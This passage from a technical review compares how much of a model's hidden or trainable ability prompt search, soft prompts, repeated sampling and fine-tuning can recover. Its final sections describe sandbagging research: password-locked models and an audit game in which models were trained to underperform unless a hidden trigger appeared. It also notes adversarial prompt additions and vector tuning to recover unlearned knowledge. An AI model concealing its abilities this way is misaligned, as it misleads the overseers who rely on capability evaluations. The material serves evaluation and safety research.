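Here $s_0$ is the starting score, $C$ is the amount of training and $A$ is the fitted ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of training at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ controls how abruptly the score rises. The table gives measured scores for Qwen3-8B as percentages, with the fitted ceilings in brackets.

| Task | Start | GEPA alone | RL alone | Both together |
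|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 (43.0) | 43.7 (47.4) |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 (17.3) | 22.9 (25.0) |

The recovered share is 40% on CodeIO and 44% on HoVer-hard using the measured RL scores, or 37% and 51% using the fitted ceilings. The HoVer-hard fit is evidently unreliable, because the RL run scored above its fitted ceiling. The measured 19.7 may itself be slightly too high, since it comes from the best checkpoint of a noisy run.

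On mathematics, RL's fitted ceiling was 46.4%, and prompts contributed almost nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues trained prompts and weights together, the score rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and the new weights alone accounted for nearly all of the gain. But they used a different model for this test. The public Qwen3-8B already did so well on these problems that they trained their own version from an earlier stage, and it was noticeably worse at following instructions. A model that follows its prompt poorly will gain little from a better one. Most models that evaluators test follow instructions well, so this result probably understates what prompts could do for them.

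The results differ most from the earlier paper's on HoVer. GEPA beat full-parameter GRPO on Agrawal and colleagues' simplified version, but on HoVer-hard, which is nearly the same task, RL gained more than twice as much as GEPA. One likely reason is longer RL training. The CodeIO comparison comes after 1,100 steps of 256 rollouts each, or about 280,000 rollouts, nearly twelve times the GRPO budget in the earlier study. HoVer-hard also has harder questions, and its starting prompt already explains what the query is for, so GEPA had less to fix.

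GEPA had an advantage in this comparison because GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, rewrote the prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model. Even so, 30.2% and 10.1% are only lower bounds, and a better search would raise the recovered share.

### Training prompts and weights together

Tiwari and colleagues' main proposal, fast-slow training, alternates between the two methods. After every six RL steps, GEPA updates a set of four or eight prompts to suit the model's current weights. RL then spreads its attempts at each question across these prompts and reinforces the attempts that worked best. This beat both RL alone and GEPA alone (see the table above). An earlier system, BetterTogether, combined prompt optimization with fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts and also did better than either method alone, according to *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model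 Programs* (2025).

Running GEPA and RL one after the other works less well. When training began with a GEPA prompt in place, RL reached 41.5% on CodeIO, compared with 41.4% without one. On HoVer-hard, it reached 19.3% with the prompt and 19.7% without. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that RL eventually learns the same task knowledge that the prompt contains. Running GEPA after RL helped more, raising the HoVer-hard score from 16.4% to 19.3% in a separate test where fast-slow training scored 21.2%. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model should therefore still search for a good prompt afterwards, because the score from weight training alone will be too low.

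The trained weights can also come to depend on their prompt. After 650 steps of fast-slow training, the model scored 43.1% on CodeIO with the prompt that had evolved alongside it and 25.1% without it. Someone who tested those weights with an ordinary prompt would have missed most of what the training achieved. The effect resembles the password-locked models described earlier, although here nobody intended to hide anything.

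Prompt search can make RL work even when the model never succeeds at first. Tiwari and colleagues built a puzzle in which a model has to find the path between two points in a network. The starting point has 25 branches, and only one leads to the goal. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 50 puzzles in 16 attempts each, so RL had nothing to reinforce. With RL alone, the score stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With fast-slow training, it began to rise at around step 50. GEPA turned the scoring program's comments on where a path had gone wrong into advice, which produced the first few successes for RL to reinforce. A flat RL curve is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot learn a task, at least if nobody has tried other prompts.

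### Why prompt search stalls on mathematics

GEPA's weakest result against RL was in mathematics, and Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *p1*. They used RL to train a model that writes prompts and kept the weights of the model doing the task fixed. This is still input-space search, as is using RL to tune a soft prompt. The method steadily improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on IFBench but did not improve it on AIME problems, and GEPA showed the same pattern.

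A search can only improve a prompt if it can tell good candidates from bad ones. Suppose it tries $N$ prompts on $K$ questions and samples $M$ answers to each question. Let $p$ be the chance that the model answers a given question correctly with a given prompt, and let $v$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over all the prompts and questions. Let $D$ be the variance of the prompts' true scores, meaning the scores they would get if sampling added no error. Gao and colleagues show that the expected variance of the measured scores has two parts:

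$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{v}{KM} \;+\; D$$

The first term is luck in sampling the answers, and the second is real differences between the prompts. The real differences were larger than the luck on IFBench, but luck dominated on AIME. With one answer to each of 30 problems, a prompt's score can easily be off by eight or nine points, which hides any modest improvement.

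Averaging over more problems reduces the effect of chance on scores, but it can also reduce the real differences between prompts. For example, a model might solve one problem 80% of the time and another 40% of the time with prompt A, and the reverse with prompt B. The prompts differ by 40 points on each problem, but both average 60%, so no amount of sampling will reveal a difference in their average scores.

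Gao and colleagues found signs of this on AIME, where the real differences shrank faster than the noise as they added problems. If a prompt's effects on different problems were unrelated, both would shrink at the same rate, so the faster decline suggests that prompts that helped with some problems tended to hurt on others. On IFBench, the ratio between the two stayed constant. They take this as a sign that a good prompt helps with most IFBench questions, although unrelated effects would also produce a constant ratio.

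Their remedy, called p1, trains the prompt writer only on the small group of problems where results differed most between candidate prompts. Trained on just two problems from AIME 2024, the prompt writer produced a prompt that raised the model's score from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026. Scores on two other competitions rose by 4.7 and 1.5 points. Prompts from GEPA, and from the prompt writer when it was trained on all 30 problems, left scores close to their starting values.

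This pair was the best of five selections that they tried, and training on one particular problem lowered the AIME 2025 score to 45.0%. For a smaller model, the best gain on AIME 2025 was 1.4 points. On IFBench, training on fewer questions produced worse prompts. The method is therefore unreliable, but the same prompt improved the scores in all four competitions, so its success is unlikely to be luck. Ordinary searches missed a prompt that added seven points. GEPA's 32.00% on AIME in the earlier comparison may likewise have been well below what Qwen3-8B could score with the right prompt.

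### Better prompt writers find more

Most optimizers use an existing language model to rewrite the prompt, so they are limited by how well that model writes prompts. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) instead trains a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts. This model sees ten of another model's attempts, with the correct answers, and writes one prompt for the whole benchmark. Its reward is the other model's score with that prompt. The other model's weights never change.

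The task model was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On a set of logic puzzles, it scored about 35% with a plain prompt and 52% with prompts from the trained writer. With prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, much larger models without this training, it scored 45% and 41%. The trained writer also did best on a collection of hard reasoning problems, ahead of GEPA and another optimizer, TextGrad. But on a planning benchmark, prompts from Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 58%, ahead of GEPA at 51% and the trained writer at 47%. On a logic benchmark that the writer had not trained on, GEPA scored highest at 66%, compared with 53–54% for the trained writers.

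Singhal and colleagues also asked each model to revise its own prompts after seeing new attempts. With one exception, the gains were under three points. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts leveled off, but the trained writer's prompts scored about seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempts. An evaluator who saw only the plateau might have mistaken it for the task model's limit, when better prompts may still exist after a search stops improving.

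Some of these gains may be easy to get without any search. The task model ran at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, and Singhal and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks on which higher effort helps a lot. They believe most of a prompt's effect comes from guiding the model's reasoning. An evaluator would normally turn the effort up first, and a prompt might then add less. The study also includes no weight-trained version of the task model, so a recovered share can't be calculated from it.

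Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) hands the whole search to an AI agent, which decides what to test, when to go back to an earlier prompt and which prompt to submit. The agent beat GEPA on every prompt-optimization task in the comparison, with the same number of calls to the model under test and for less than $20 a run.

Using more compute does not seem to help much. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) compares methods that use different amounts of compute on four datasets and finds no significant correlation between the gain and either the number of model calls or the number of tokens. This may be because the extra compute goes to testing bad candidates or making small changes to similar instructions. Evaluators would probably gain more from running several different optimizers than from running one for longer.

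Each capability also needs its own search. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), optimized prompts raised scores by 7.1 points on the task they were optimized for and lowered them by 0.3 points on other tasks. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that optimizers that do well on logical reasoning can substantially lower mathematics scores.

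Prompts can transfer between models more easily than between tasks, but not dependably. Prompts that GEPA had optimized for Qwen3-8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Singhal and colleagues tested their trained prompt writer on models it had not trained with. Its prompts raised scores by an average of 12.3 points for gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the original task model, but lowered them by 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. An evaluator with limited access to a model could try prompts on a cheaper one first, but would still need to test them on the real target.

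### Advice and knowledge in the winning prompts

A higher score counts as elicitation only if the prompt did not supply the skill. This is worth checking with GEPA because its standard instructions direct the rewriting model to collect "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task and put it in the prompt. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GEPA's prompt for AIME contained a worked-out condition for a particular kind of geometry problem, apparently from a practice question. The successful p1 prompt contained no mathematics. It instructed the model to think aloud without tidying up and to include its doubts and dead ends. A model that does better with this prompt must already have had the ability.

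Agrawal and colleagues came closer to supplying knowledge in a side experiment on writing code for a specialised AMD processor. When the code failed, the feedback program looked up relevant passages in technical manuals, which GEPA could work into the prompt. A single prompt produced this way raised GPT-4o's average score from 4.25% to 26.85%. Much of that gain may come from the manuals, as with the French-English dictionary. The higher score is still relevant to risk because a malicious user could read the manuals too, but it is weaker evidence of what the model already knew.

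Other prompts fall somewhere in between. Tiwari and colleagues found that theirs grew into long checklists of mistakes to avoid. The one for CodeIO repeatedly tells the model to carry out the whole calculation and never to make up a number. Some of the improvement on that task therefore probably came from stopping the model from guessing, which METR's guidelines would treat as repairing a spurious failure. (An optimizer will just as readily write down a trick that exploits a flaw in the scoring, so researchers also use GEPA to look for such flaws.)

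Prompts can lower a score just as sharply. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective and had it search for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 mini fail. A few lines of irrelevant trivia, placed around an instruction about the answer format, cut the model's AIME-2025 score from 76% to 10%. The model could still do the mathematics, but it usually ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of its answer. An evaluator could accidentally write a prompt with a similar effect.

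### Experiments with agents

Many dangerous-capability evaluations test agents that take dozens of steps and use tools, but most of the experiments above involve a single answer or a short fixed pipeline. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) comes closer, with five business tasks that require several turns and tool calls. It compares GEPA with ReAPO, an optimizer that repeatedly revises a single prompt. With both optimizers, GPT-5 rewrote the prompts and did the tasks. On one of the five tasks, neither optimizer changed the starting prompt. ReAPO did better on three of the other four, but in one case it adopted an instruction that hurt performance early on and kept it in every later version. GEPA can recover from such a mistake because it keeps other prompts to return to.

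This comparison is between two prompt optimizers and includes no weight-trained agent, so we can't calculate a recovered share from it. The share for agents could turn out higher or lower. A long task produces detailed records of what went wrong, which suits a method that learns from text. But it also requires the agent to get many separate decisions right, and one fixed set of instructions may help with some and hurt with others, as happened with the AIME problems.

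## Soft prompts compared with weight training

GEPA and similar optimizers work by trial and error because gradient descent cannot move gradually from one word to another. Gradient descent can, however, tune a soft prompt, whose vectors can take any value. Researchers can therefore run the same training algorithm on the same data twice, once to tune only a soft prompt and once to train all the weights. In the most direct experiment of this kind, on mathematics problems, soft prompts recovered between 13% and 69% of weight training's gain in average accuracy. On the largest model, they recovered 21–23%.

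### Training a soft prompt

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the method in its current form. The trainer places a few vectors $P$ in front of the vectors for the question $X$, starting from random values or from copies of real tokens. Gradient descent then adjusts $P$ to raise the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $Y$, while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Over many examples, the aim is

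$$\max_{P} \sum_{(X,Y)} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

RL can tune $P$ as well, using scores for the model's own answers instead of $Y$.

Soft prompt tuning and weight training both need white-box access to compute gradients. Using a soft prompt also requires more than an ordinary interface, which accepts only text and can't take vectors that match no token. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, counts this as a safety advantage, because a published soft prompt is little use to an attacker without white-box access. Anyone can tune a soft prompt on an open-weight model, but they could also train its weights.

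For an evaluator, soft prompts are mainly useful for estimating how much inputs alone can change a model's behavior, since they can do anything text prompts of the same length can. However, gradient descent may not find the best soft prompt.

### How much one vector can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, in principle enough to specify 1,931 tokens. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this capacity a frozen model can use. They tuned a single vector to make the model reproduce a given passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, at 99% accuracy per token.

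Part of the result came from the model's own knowledge of English, and with random words the limit was 792 tokens. The vector supplied about 4,900 bits for passages from books and 4,500 for random words, both well over 200 times what one token can carry.

Storing information in a vector does not make it useful to the model. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining 1% of errors tended to fall on the first two tokens, after which the model wrote something completely different. They fixed this by lengthening the target passage one token at a time. But when they placed such a vector before multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell, even when the input also included the original passage. When the model had to write out its answers, it lost nearly all its ability. The vector evidently steers the model into reciting. A soft prompt tuned on many different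 questions is less prone to this, but its capacity still doesn't reliably predict how well it will work. It could also store the answers to its practice questions, so retesting on new ones is essential.

### Supervised soft prompts since 2021

Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts with fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, most of which ask the model to choose between a few labels. They used T5 models of several sizes. Soft prompts did much worse than fine-tuning on the small models, but the gap shrank with size and closed at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a soft prompt of a single vector gave strong results. Text prompts did much worse. GPT-3, though 16 times larger, scored 71.8 with worked examples in its prompt, against 89.3 for the fine-tuned T5. *Delta Tuning* (2022) likewise found that soft prompts did extremely badly on small models.

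If the trend had held for all tasks, soft prompts would be an adequate substitute for fine-tuning on today's much larger models. Later results are mixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, trained models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization. The gap again narrowed with size, but full fine-tuning benefited more from additional examples. They fitted the loss with the formula

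$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples, $X$ is another factor such as the length of the soft prompt, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes. For prompt length, $\alpha$ was far below 0.01, so doubling the number of vectors cuts the avoidable loss by well under 1%. Lack of room in the prompt is therefore unlikely to be the main limit, just as extra vectors did little for the two-coin mixture.

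*LoRA-PAR* (2025) reports that supervised training raised Llama-2-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 13.3% to 26.31% with a soft prompt and to 31.86% with LoRA. The soft prompt therefore achieved 70% of LoRA's gain. It achieved only 46% of the gain from the paper's own variant of LoRA, which reached 41.85%.

The worst result for soft prompts comes from *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 27 datasets. The untrained model averaged about 56.6, LoRA raised the average to 80.1, and soft prompts of 100 vectors lowered it to 50.0. This is partly a failure of optimization. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.00005 for every method and expect that tuning it for each dataset would help soft prompts. Lester and colleagues had used 0.3, although with a different optimizer. *A Survey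 on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) also describes soft prompts as slow to converge and sensitive to the learning rate and starting values. An evaluator could easily mistake a low score from a badly tuned soft prompt for a missing capability.

The number of trainable parameters does not explain the gap in this benchmark. BitFit, which adjusts only some constants inside the network, averaged 75.3 with 163,840 trainable parameters, while the lower-scoring soft prompt had 409,600. The location of the trained parameters seems to matter more than their number, at least until the number becomes very small. In RL, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the smallest adapters, including rank-1 LoRA, whose matrices have only one column or row, severely limited gains in reasoning. Larger LoRA adapters recovered a median of 98% of full training's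 improvement in loss across 72 matched comparisons in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). An evaluator who can train weights therefore gives up little by using LoRA, but may give up a lot by using a soft prompt.

### The same reinforcement learning on prompts and on weights

*How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) ran GRPO on soft prompts and on full weights, using the same 7,500 mathematics problems. It used three models, two of which (marked "Base") had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The soft-prompt runs trained two prompts of 32 vectors each. Both started as text instructions written by GPT-5.4, one about setting up equations and the other about splitting a problem into cases.

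Two prompts trained on the same reward can drift towards the same behaviour. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues developed IMAX, which trains a small classifier to guess from a question and answer which of the two prompts the model had used. The reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ under prompt $z$ becomes

$$R(x,y) + 0.01 \log q(z \mid x, y)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right prompt. The second term is zero if the classifier is certain and correct, and negative otherwise, so the prompts earn slightly more when they produce recognizably different answers. A coin-flip guess costs about 0.007.

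The table gives scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model tried each problem four times. "Average" is the percentage of tries that were correct, and "any of four" is the percentage of problems with at least one correct try. The last column gives the recovered shares for soft prompts with GRPO and with IMAX added.

| Model and measure | Start | Text prompts | Soft, GRPO | Soft, IMAX | All weights | Recovered shares |
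|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, average | 32.85 | 34.35 | 34.80 | 42.30 | 47.55 | 13%, 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, any of four | 49.60 | 50.20 | 49.40 | 60.00 | 60.20 | −2%, 98% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, average | 30.00 | 27.50 | 43.45 | 50.45 | 59.80 | 45%, 69% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, any of four | 52.00 | 51.20 | 57.60 | 69.20 | 69.20 | 33%, 100% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average | 33.65 | 33.60 | 40.20 | 41.00 | 65.30 | 21%, 23% |
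| Qwen3-8B-Base, any of four | 58.60 | 59.80 | 66.40 | 67.20 | 74.20 | 50%, 55% |

On the 8B model, full training added nearly 32 points to average accuracy and soft prompts added about 7. The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.9 points, so the difference between the two soft-prompt methods could be chance, but the gap between them and full training is too large for that. These errors reflect only the choice of questions, and another training run might give different scores. The text prompts did not improve average accuracy on this model, but nobody had optimized them, so the result is weak evidence about what a search like GEPA's could find.

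The share also fell as the problems got harder. On the 8B model, soft prompts recovered 25–41% of the gain in average accuracy on GSM8K but only 3–9% on Minerva Math, which has university-level questions. On AIME 2025, the untrained model got 4 of 120 tries right and the fully trained model got 20. Soft prompts got 1 right with plain GRPO and 4 with IMAX. The smaller models scored too low on AIME to show any pattern. This experiment suggests that soft prompts recover least on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and dangerous-capability evaluations often use such tasks.

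The largest model had a lower share than the 4B model, contrary to the 2021 trend. Short training may be one reason. Xu and colleagues tuned the soft prompts for 300 steps with the same settings on every model, and the 8B prompts might have needed more. The published settings cover only the soft-prompt runs, so it is unclear whether the full-weight runs were equally long. IMAX needed between a third and a sixth of the GPU time of full GRPO, so a tester could train the prompts for longer and still use less GPU time than full GRPO.

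The performance of soft prompts also depends on the training signal. On the 1.5B model, supervised training of soft prompts lowered average accuracy from 32.85 to 28.50, while RL with IMAX on a single soft prompt raised it to 40.30. Soft prompts' poor results in supervised experiments may therefore understate what they could achieve with RL.

The results on AMC, another school mathematics competition, should be interpreted with caution. Full training lowered average accuracy from 35.28 to 22.79 for the 1.5B model and from 22.83 to 9.78 for the 4B model, but raised it from 18.58 to 47.46 for the 8B model. The standard errors imply a test of about 1,200 questions, which is too many for chance to explain the drops. The same training helped both smaller models on other mathematics tests, so they seem more likely to have answered in a format the grader did not accept than to have lost skill. Xu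 and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

The paper's text and table also disagree about AMC. According to the text, soft prompts raised the 1.5B model's any-of-four score from 46.04 to 69.22. In the table, the starting score is 68.22, and 46.04 is the score after full training, so soft prompts raised the score by one point. A recovered share for AMC would be meaningless on the two smaller models.

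### Repeated sampling as elicitation

On the 8B model, the soft prompts' share more than doubles when one success in four tries is enough. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, called pass@$k$, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (its pass@128). Repeated sampling is therefore a form of elicitation that needs neither gradients nor a better prompt, but it does need some way to recognize a correct answer. If the task is to write a program that passes certain tests, a user can keep sampling until one passes. Without such a check, the user has to find a correct answer among many wrong ones.

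In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the untrained 8B model averaged 33.65 on a single try and scored 58.60 when one correct answer in four tries was enough. Four tries with checked answers thus achieved 79% of what full RL added to single-try accuracy. With the IMAX prompts, four checked tries scored 67.20, slightly above the fully trained model's single-try average of 65.30. The fully trained model scored 74.20 when it also had four tries.

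*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of tries. RL-trained models did better with few tries, but their base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of tries grew. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries.

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problems A and B 2% of the time each, and RL raises A to 60% while lowering B to zero. Average accuracy rises from 2% to 30%. With 128 tries at each problem, though, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each one, and the trained model can solve only A.

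Lucky guesses could inflate such scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions it solved. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They also found that the base model already gave reasonable probability to the reasoning trained models produced. They concluded that current RL mostly makes existing successes more common. By contrast, they found that training a model to imitate a stronger one can add new patterns of reasoning.

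Repeated sampling with a checker is a generous test because the user has to supply the checker. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need one. It raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power and rescales, which favours answers that the model already finds likely. With a power of 4, three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 87%, 11% and 2% likely. Computing this for every possible answer is infeasible, so the algorithm approximates it by repeatedly redrawing parts of an answer. Single answers chosen this way, from a model with no extra training, were about as accurate as those from a model trained with a leading RL method, and sometimes more accurate. The method needs token probabilities and extra computation for each answer, but no gradients, so an evaluator with grey-box access could use it.

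### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that longer RL can take a model beyond what its base version could do. They restrict their own conclusion to current methods, and name continued scaling and multi-turn interaction as possible ways to go beyond the base model's abilities.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a different approach raised both pass@256 and single-try accuracy for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The approach uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies RL. But Yue and colleagues already accept that a teacher can add new reasoning, so the result does not show whether RL can do so alone.

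No finite number of tries can prove that an ability is absent, either. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, and RL might be raising that rate instead of creating a skill. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Evaluators can more usefully ask how many tries a user could afford to run and check.

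Making rare successes common can itself be dangerous. An agent that completes each step of a 20-step task 80% of the time, and cannot retry failed steps, finishes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes about 67% of the time. A high score for completing single steps in at least one of many attempts therefore does not show that prompting matches weight training on the whole task. Prompting comes closer if the agent can check each step and try again.

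### Counting vectors to measure distance

The recovered share measures how much of a gain the inputs reached, but not how much prompting it took. Nordby, an independent researcher, proposes to count the vectors. For a model $M$, a set of task data $D$ and a target loss $T$, the conditional distance is the smallest number of soft-prompt vectors that brings the loss down to the target:

$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{\, n : L(M,D,n) \le T \,\}$$

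Here $L(M,D,n)$ is the loss with a tuned soft prompt of $n$ vectors. A behaviour that needs one vector is close to what the model does naturally, while one that needs hundreds is far from it. If no number of vectors can produce the behaviour, it may be impossible to elicit through inputs. When a task has no obvious target loss, Nordby looks for the point at which adding vectors stops reducing the loss.

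The clearest example is a task in which the model repeats a single token indefinitely. On a model with 70 million parameters, the loss was 19.1 without a soft prompt, 1.81 with one vector and 0.0004 with four. A loss of 1.81 corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% for the correct next token, and 0.0004 to 99.96%. Reaching a target loss of 0.01 therefore takes at most four vectors. Repeating a nine-token phrase was harder for the same model. Four vectors left a loss of 2.37, and it took 64 to reduce it to 0.005.

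Chess was much harder to elicit. On the 70-million-parameter model, the loss in predicting moves fell from 2.99 to 1.11 with 64 vectors and levelled off at 0.994 with 512. Even the best-scoring model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the models had little real chess ability to find, and that the vectors were activating scattered parts of the models to imitate the format of chess notation. An evaluator who looked only at the falling loss might have concluded that the models had real chess ability.

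These models have only 70 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and most runs stopped before training had converged. On a pathfinding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16 for two of the three models, although a well-tuned longer prompt should do at least as well. A measured distance is therefore only an upper bound, since better tuning might reach the same loss with fewer vectors.

Distances are also hard to compare between models. Larger models usually have longer vectors, and Kuratov and colleagues found that a single vector supplied about 400 bits of information on a 160-million-parameter model and 4,900 on Llama-3.1-8B. If a large model needs fewer vectors to produce a behaviour, it may already be closer to that behaviour, or each vector may be supplying more of the information needed to produce it.

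Nordby also used soft prompts to undo fine-tuning. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained for chat had become slightly worse than its original version at predicting ordinary web text. Adding 64 tuned vectors to each model's input reduced the difference in loss from 0.025 to 0.009. Much of what the fine-tuning had changed could thus be reversed through the input alone. Attackers rely on the same effect when they tune vectors to recover knowledge from a model trained to forget it.

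## Experiments on models whose abilities were hidden or removed

When a prompt search fails to find an ability in an ordinary model, the model may lack the ability or the search may have missed it. Some researchers therefore take a model that has a known ability and hide or remove that ability. Because they know what the model could do before, they can tell when a search has failed to recover it. In most of these experiments, a little fine-tuning restored far more of the ability than prompts did, although prompts restored more in a few cases.

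### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues made their password-locked models by fine-tuning a capable model on a mixture of good and bad answers. If a prompt contained the password, the model learned to imitate a strong model. If it did not, the model learned to imitate a much weaker one, usually with a billion parameters. The training data was

$$D = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \,\cup\, \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

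where $x$ is a problem and $y$ an answer to it. The password was an ordinary sentence telling the model that the problem was special and needed careful reading. To make the lock specific, the researchers put a wrong password in 80% of the prompts that had weak answers. Some of the wrong passwords also asked the model to be careful.

Password-locked models seem to offer a clean but possibly unusually hard test of prompt search. They are built so that a short text prompt restores full performance, but optimizers such as GEPA need each small change to raise the score a little. If a nearly correct password works no better than a random sentence, the scores don't show which changes bring the prompt closer to the password.

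Greenblatt and colleagues did not run a prompt search. They consider their models a poor fit for testing one because they made no special effort to make the locks withstand clever prompts. If a search succeeded, it might only have found a weak spot in the lock. If it failed, the reason might be that the password is arbitrary, and we could learn little from that about skills that a natural request would bring out.

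The paper's only remark about prompting is that a few worked examples in the prompt were sometimes not enough to restore the model's performance on multiple-choice questions, whereas fine-tuning usually was. This comparison has a similar problem, because the researchers had put a correctly answered example in every multiple-choice prompt during locking, and so had trained the model to answer badly despite such examples.

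### Unlocking the models by training

The experiments covered four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

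The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. In the code-explanation task, training on reference answers left the model well below its score with the password, while training on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate closed nearly all of the gap. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of its hidden ability, however many examples it saw. An evaluator who has only mediocre answers to train on could therefore greatly underestimate a model's abilities.

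RL, which needs no example answers, was less reliable. In the simplest version, the model made 640 attempts, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanation, but only when the locked model's visible answers were already good enough. In mathematics, the model had learned to imitate a one-billion-parameter model that is very bad at such problems, so it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. RL failed on models locked to produce random tokens. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre answers first often made RL work better.

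Training usually unlocked abilities beyond those covered by the examples. Training on algebra also restored the model's ability in geometry, even when each subject had its own password. This is encouraging for evaluators because they rarely have good answers for every part of a test.

These locks may have been shallow. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's own poor answers raised the score slightly. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, instead of adding it to a finished model. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, though the total was still small.

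### Prompting and training in a blind audit

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models they had locked. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could do as well without that knowledge. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. In the project, led from AISI, a red team prepared ten models, five for a practice round and five for the main round, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging.

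Two of the models in the main round, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team had trained these 70-billion-parameter models to imitate one with 8 billion parameters. Cedar did this on many tasks unless given its password, a string of reserved tokens that never occur in normal text. Oak did it only on hacking puzzles that required tools, and its password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools.

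The blue team first had 160 person-hours for prompting, reading transcripts and examining the models' internal activity. It tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some deliberately irrelevant. It judged only one of the five models correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Prompts had raised Cedar's scores less than they raised those of an honest 8-billion-parameter model.

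The team then had 80 more hours, when it could also train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned the model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password on every task where the team tried this. The same method worked on Oak, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking puzzles, and the researchers confirmed the result only afterwards.

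The number of correct overall verdicts rose only from one to two, partly because training also raised the scores of some honest models. This is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging, but it matters less for elicitation.

On the hacking puzzles, a prompt raised Oak's score by about 8 percentage points, the password by 13, and training on one solution by about 35. The prompt therefore achieved around 60% of the gain from the password and 23% of the gain from training. Both percentages are rough, because with just 78 puzzles a single score can easily be off by five points. Training raised the score much more than the password did, so the score with the password was not the limit of what the model could do.

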